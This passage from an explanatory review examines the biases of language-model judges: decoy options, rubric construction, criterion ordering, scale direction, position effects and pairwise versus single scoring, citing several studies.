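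A comparison with Kev-4B supports this explanation. This small open model scores each option independently and then converts the scores into shares. Its odds moved by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers added a label. On the difficult texts, Kev-4B was right 75% of the time with two options, slightly above Jev's 73%. With 255 options (all the labels in the set plus unrelated ones), Kev-4B fell to 59% and Jev only to 68%. Each extra label gives an independent scorer another chance to rate a wrong answer too highly, and it can't use the other options to correct that score. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate this cause.

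Scoring options independently can also lower the right label's probability by counting the same wrong answer twice. When the researchers added a paraphrase of the rival label, Jev's probability for the right label barely changed, falling from 66% to 64%. Independent scoring would have cut it to about 49%. The right label would still have ranked first, so this matters more to someone who relies on the probability than to someone who needs only the top choice.

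The researchers also tested a third model, the general language model Qwen3.5-4B-Base, by putting all the labels in its prompt and reading their probabilities directly. Adding one label typically moved its odds by 0.7 to 1.1, at least twice as much as it moved Jev's.

Asking about each beer on the menu separately would prevent the third beer from changing the scores of the other two, but it would not show whether a model then chooses the right beer for a particular shopper. The loss of accuracy might be smaller with three beers than with 128 labels, but it couldn't be measured the same way because the beer choice has no single right answer.

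### Criteria written before or after the answers

The alternative to asking for an overall yes or no is to score each option on a rubric. Most research on this concerns language model judges, which score or compare texts such as essays and chatbot answers. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish rubrics based on the task from rubrics based on answers that a model has already given. Some of the second kind are designed specifically to tell the candidate answers apart.

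A decoy could still affect the judgment through a rubric of that kind. Suppose a judge sees only the two good beers and writes two criteria that separate them, "costs under $2" and "rated at least 60". Each beer meets one. With the decoy on the menu, the judge may instead set the quality threshold just above the worst beer, at "rated at least 50". The cheap beer now meets both criteria, while the expensive one still meets only one. The decoy could also affect the result on the rescaled scoring sheet, but here it does so by changing the written standard.

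Experiments that compare criteria written before and after seeing the answers, with everything else equal, are hard to find. Criteria written beforehand cannot be influenced by the answers, but they can omit an important quality that nobody anticipated, and a judge cannot apply a criterion that its rubric lacks. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026), in which models inferred criteria from a task's instructions and source documents, shows this problem.

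One compromise is to revise a rubric using one set of answers and then apply it to a second set. A decoy in the second set then cannot affect the criteria, although flaws in the first set still can.

### Locked and adjustable rubrics

In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested such revisions in a pre-specified experiment with 129,770 requests. Five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judged news summaries, medical conversations and chat replies. The researchers used a fifth of the material to find the rubric clauses on which the judges disagreed most. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote those clauses, and the judges applied the new rubric to the rest of the material. The editing did not use human ratings, so the researchers could check the result against them.

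| Material | Change in agreement among judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| Medical conversations | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| Chat replies | +0.027 | +0.005 |

On all these measures, 1 is perfect agreement. Only the increase among judges of news summaries met the researchers' standard for an effect. The judges became more consistent but no closer to the experts. Editing randomly chosen clauses instead gave slightly better agreement with people on all three kinds of material, though each difference was small enough to be due to chance.

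Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found the same problem in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, which compared Jev and a similar model with three language model judges. On all seven sets of texts with graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. When Jev was most confident in a wrong verdict, the language models repeated its error 96% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors were independent. If several shopping models share a bias towards the target, asking all of them will make the biased choice look safer without correcting the bias.

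By contrast, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, had a model turn a human rubric into a checklist once and used that checklist unchanged for every text. The judge marked each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and had to cite evidence from the text. They then used 200 human-scored texts to convert the judge's marks to the human scale.

When GPT-4o judged student essays, the method's agreement with human scores was 0.71, compared with 0.44 when the model gave one overall score and 0.49 for the best of the other methods. But when the smaller Llama 3.1 8B judged summaries, the method reached 0.21, lower than the 0.26 reached by a simpler checklist.

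These figures exaggerate the benefit of locking, because the researchers adjusted only their own method to the 200 human scores. Hong and colleagues report further tests in which this advantage did not explain all of the gain. But the main comparison tests a fixed checklist, cited evidence and adjustment to human scores together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

There is a simpler reason to lock the criteria when a model judges several candidates. *PReMISE* (2026) argues that one model with two rubrics is in effect two evaluators. If a panel revises its rubric halfway through a shortlist without rescoring the earlier candidates, different evaluators will in effect have scored the first and last candidates. Detailed criteria also help only partly. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), they made judges less sensitive to prompt wording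 but only slightly more reliable.

### One criterion at a time

A judge can also score each criterion in a separate call or all of them together. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods for scoring how well chatbot answers followed instructions. The table gives the correlation between the judge's ranking and the human ranking, where 0 means no relation.

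| Judge | One criterion per call | All criteria in one call | One overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

When the judges received all the criteria together, they leaned heavily towards answering yes. Judging each criterion in a separate call produced answers closer to those of the human experts. For essays, however, the correlation differed by less than 0.06 between separate and combined calls, and was sometimes higher with combined calls.

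Splitting the judgment into criteria worked no better than asking for one overall score. The last column compares the models with people's overall ratings, and the others compare them with people's answers on each criterion, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Huynh and colleagues suggest that counting the criteria met may be too crude, because people care about some criteria more than others.

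*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) shows how the presence of other criteria changes a verdict. On a sample of medical conversations, the researchers compared each model's verdicts when it judged the criteria in separate calls with its verdicts when it judged them all in one call. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict on 89% of individual criteria, but all the verdicts matched for only 36% of conversations. If each conversation had ten criteria and verdicts changed independently, an 89% match rate would leave all verdicts unchanged in about 0.89¹⁰ = 31% of conversations, so changes to individual verdicts at this rate are enough to explain the result.

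The researchers then trained models to give the same verdicts in a combined call as in separate ones. Training raised Qwen3-8B's share of fully consistent samples on scientific questions from 22% to 59%, but it did not help Qwen3-32B on the medical conversations. Consistency was measured against the model's own separate verdicts, so greater consistency does not mean the verdicts were more accurate.

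Scoring each criterion in a separate call does not always change the results. Rao and Callison-Burch had their language model judges score criteria separately and together on nine sets of texts, and reached the same main conclusions. Jev's questions did not affect each other at all, perhaps because it writes no text, whereas a language model that answers several criteria in sequence has its earlier verdicts in its input when it gives the next one.

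One reason to separate criteria is to prevent the halo effect, but it is hard to say whether models show it more than people do. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a measure of this effect for the same human raters ranged from 0 to 0.26 when the researchers analysed people alone, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when they analysed people and models together. Whether models appeared to show more or less of the effect than people depended on the analysis and the set of essays.

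### The order of score levels and criteria

A rubric is a list, so an AI judge may favour a score because of its position. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed the order in which five judges read the descriptions of scores 1 to 5, without changing what any score meant. Between 20% and 46% of scores changed, depending on the judge and the texts. Some would have changed anyway, because models do not always give the same score when a prompt is repeated.

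Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, measured the preference for position. They rotated the five score levels so that each score appeared equally often in every place. A judge with no preference would pick each place 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last place 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first place, picking it 28% of the time and the last 17%.

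When six judges scored several criteria in one prompt, a criterion's position also significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. In the worst case, moving a criterion changed its average score by 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

These shifts can change which answer ranks first. Xu and colleagues ranked four candidate answers using a fixed order of levels, then again using scores averaged over ten orders. The top answer differed for 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may be broken ties, since averaging produces fractional scores, while a fixed order tends to give whole numbers.

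Averaging scores over different orders improved the correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 tests, mainly for judges with a strong preference for certain positions. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones, and three orders gave roughly two thirds of the benefit of ten. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect. Adding worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced the preference by about a third.

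### The direction of the scale

A judge may also favor particular numbers. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the scale so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, then converted the scores back. They also had each judge repeat the original task to separate the effect of the reversal from ordinary inconsistency.

On news summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score 81% of the time after the scale was reversed, and GPT-5.4 did so 82% of the time. When they repeated the scoring on the original scale, Gemma gave the same score 98% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 86%. Reversing the scale therefore reduced agreement by 17 percentage points for Gemma and only 4 for GPT-5.4. Across seven judges and five sets of texts, the reduction exceeded 2 points in 30 of 35 cases.

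Kim and colleagues then averaged the scores from both directions. Agreement with human ratings rose in 13 of 14 comparisons, usually by 0.02 or less. Averaging any two scores reduces random variation, so the use of opposite directions may not explain the whole increase.

### Cues in the rubric text

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that a program could predict a judge's verdicts on answers better than chance from the rubric alone. This is not necessarily a fault, because few answers meet a very demanding criterion, which makes a verdict of "no" easy to guess.

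Their other results are more troubling. When they reversed the meaning of a criterion but kept the answer the same, the verdict should have reversed too, but it changed in only 17% of cases for one model's answers and 32% for another's. When they kept the criterion and replaced a good answer with a bad one, the verdict changed in 38% of pairs.

The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and another small model wrote the reversed criteria and the answers. Some of the reversals may have been faulty despite the researchers' checks, and stronger judges would probably do better. A user can run the same test with little effort before trusting a rubric. If the model answers yes to both "costs under $2" and "costs $2 or more" for the same beer, it is not applying the criterion.

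### Comparing two answers or scoring one

In pairwise judging, a model sees two answers and picks the better one. In single-answer scoring, it scores each answer in a separate prompt, and the higher score wins. The studies described here did not give the same judge the same answers in both formats, so they show the weaknesses of each format more clearly than which is better.

LLM judges that compare two answers often favour one because of its position, whether first or second. Scoring each answer in its own prompt avoids this, as noted in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), but the order in which the score levels are listed may still affect the score.

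Pairwise comparisons and separate scores can be inconsistent in different ways. A pairwise judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which gives no winner. Separate scores cannot form such a cycle, but they often tie, and they can change when the judge repeats the task. In Kim and colleagues' tests, repeated scores matched between 64% and 98% of the time. Repeatable scores are not necessarily correct either. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly related to human ratings.

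Kim and colleagues provide partial evidence on accuracy. They scored answers one at a time and checked the winners against known preferences. On one set of chatbot conversations, the winners matched experts' choices 73% to 81% of the time. On a broader set covering human preferences and safety, the range was 53% to 85%. Averaging both directions of the scale raised accuracy in 17 of 21 tests, partly because it left fewer ties. Without pairwise verdicts from the same judges, we can't tell whether scoring answers singly raised or lowered accuracy.

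Pairwise judging also takes more model calls. Comparing every pair among ten options takes 45 calls, or 90 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, while scoring each option separately takes ten.

### What swapping the order fixes

The usual remedy for order effects in pairwise judging is to ask the judge twice, with the answers in opposite orders. Let q be the log-odds of choosing A over B on quality alone, p the advantage of coming first and d any other bias towards A. If these effects are additive, the log-odds are q + p + d when A comes first and q − p + d when it comes second. Their average is q + d, so swapping the order removes the order effect but not the other bias.

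The result also depends on how the two verdicts are combined. Suppose answer A has odds of 4 to 1 (80%) on quality alone, and the only bias is that coming first multiplies an answer's odds by 4. A then wins 94% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. Averaging these percentages gives 72%, which still favours A but understates its lead. Averaging the log-odds gives the original 80%.

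A stricter rule accepts an option only if it wins in both orders. In this example, A would win both comparisons 47% of the time and B 3%. In the remaining 50% of cases, neither would win both, so the user would need another way to decide.

The bias d could be a preference for long answers, which Xu and colleagues list among the known faults of language model judges. It could also be the effect of a decoy, if the third option remains in the prompt. The Jev study shows the limits of swapping, since every added label still shifted the odds after the researchers averaged the results over both orders of the two main labels.

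### From grading texts to choosing among options

The rubric experiments asked models to grade summaries, essays and conversations. A beer menu gives price and quality as numbers, so a program can apply fixed criteria without a judge, and the order of the score levels no longer matters. Hiring is closer to the experiments because an applicant's written answers need interpretation. But the experiments measured how reliably a model grades a text, not whether a third applicant changes the choice between the other two.

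Scoring each option in a separate conversation keeps a decoy from affecting the scores, provided the criteria and scale do not depend on which options are present. Asking for three scores in one prompt does not prevent this effect, because the model still sees all three options. Separate scoring may lose useful comparisons, as it did when people judged unfamiliar products one at a time.

Ties are the main practical difficulty. On a five-point scale, two good options may both get a 4. If the model breaks the tie by looking at all the options again, the decoy can influence its choice again. A safer procedure would show it only the two tied options, once in each order.
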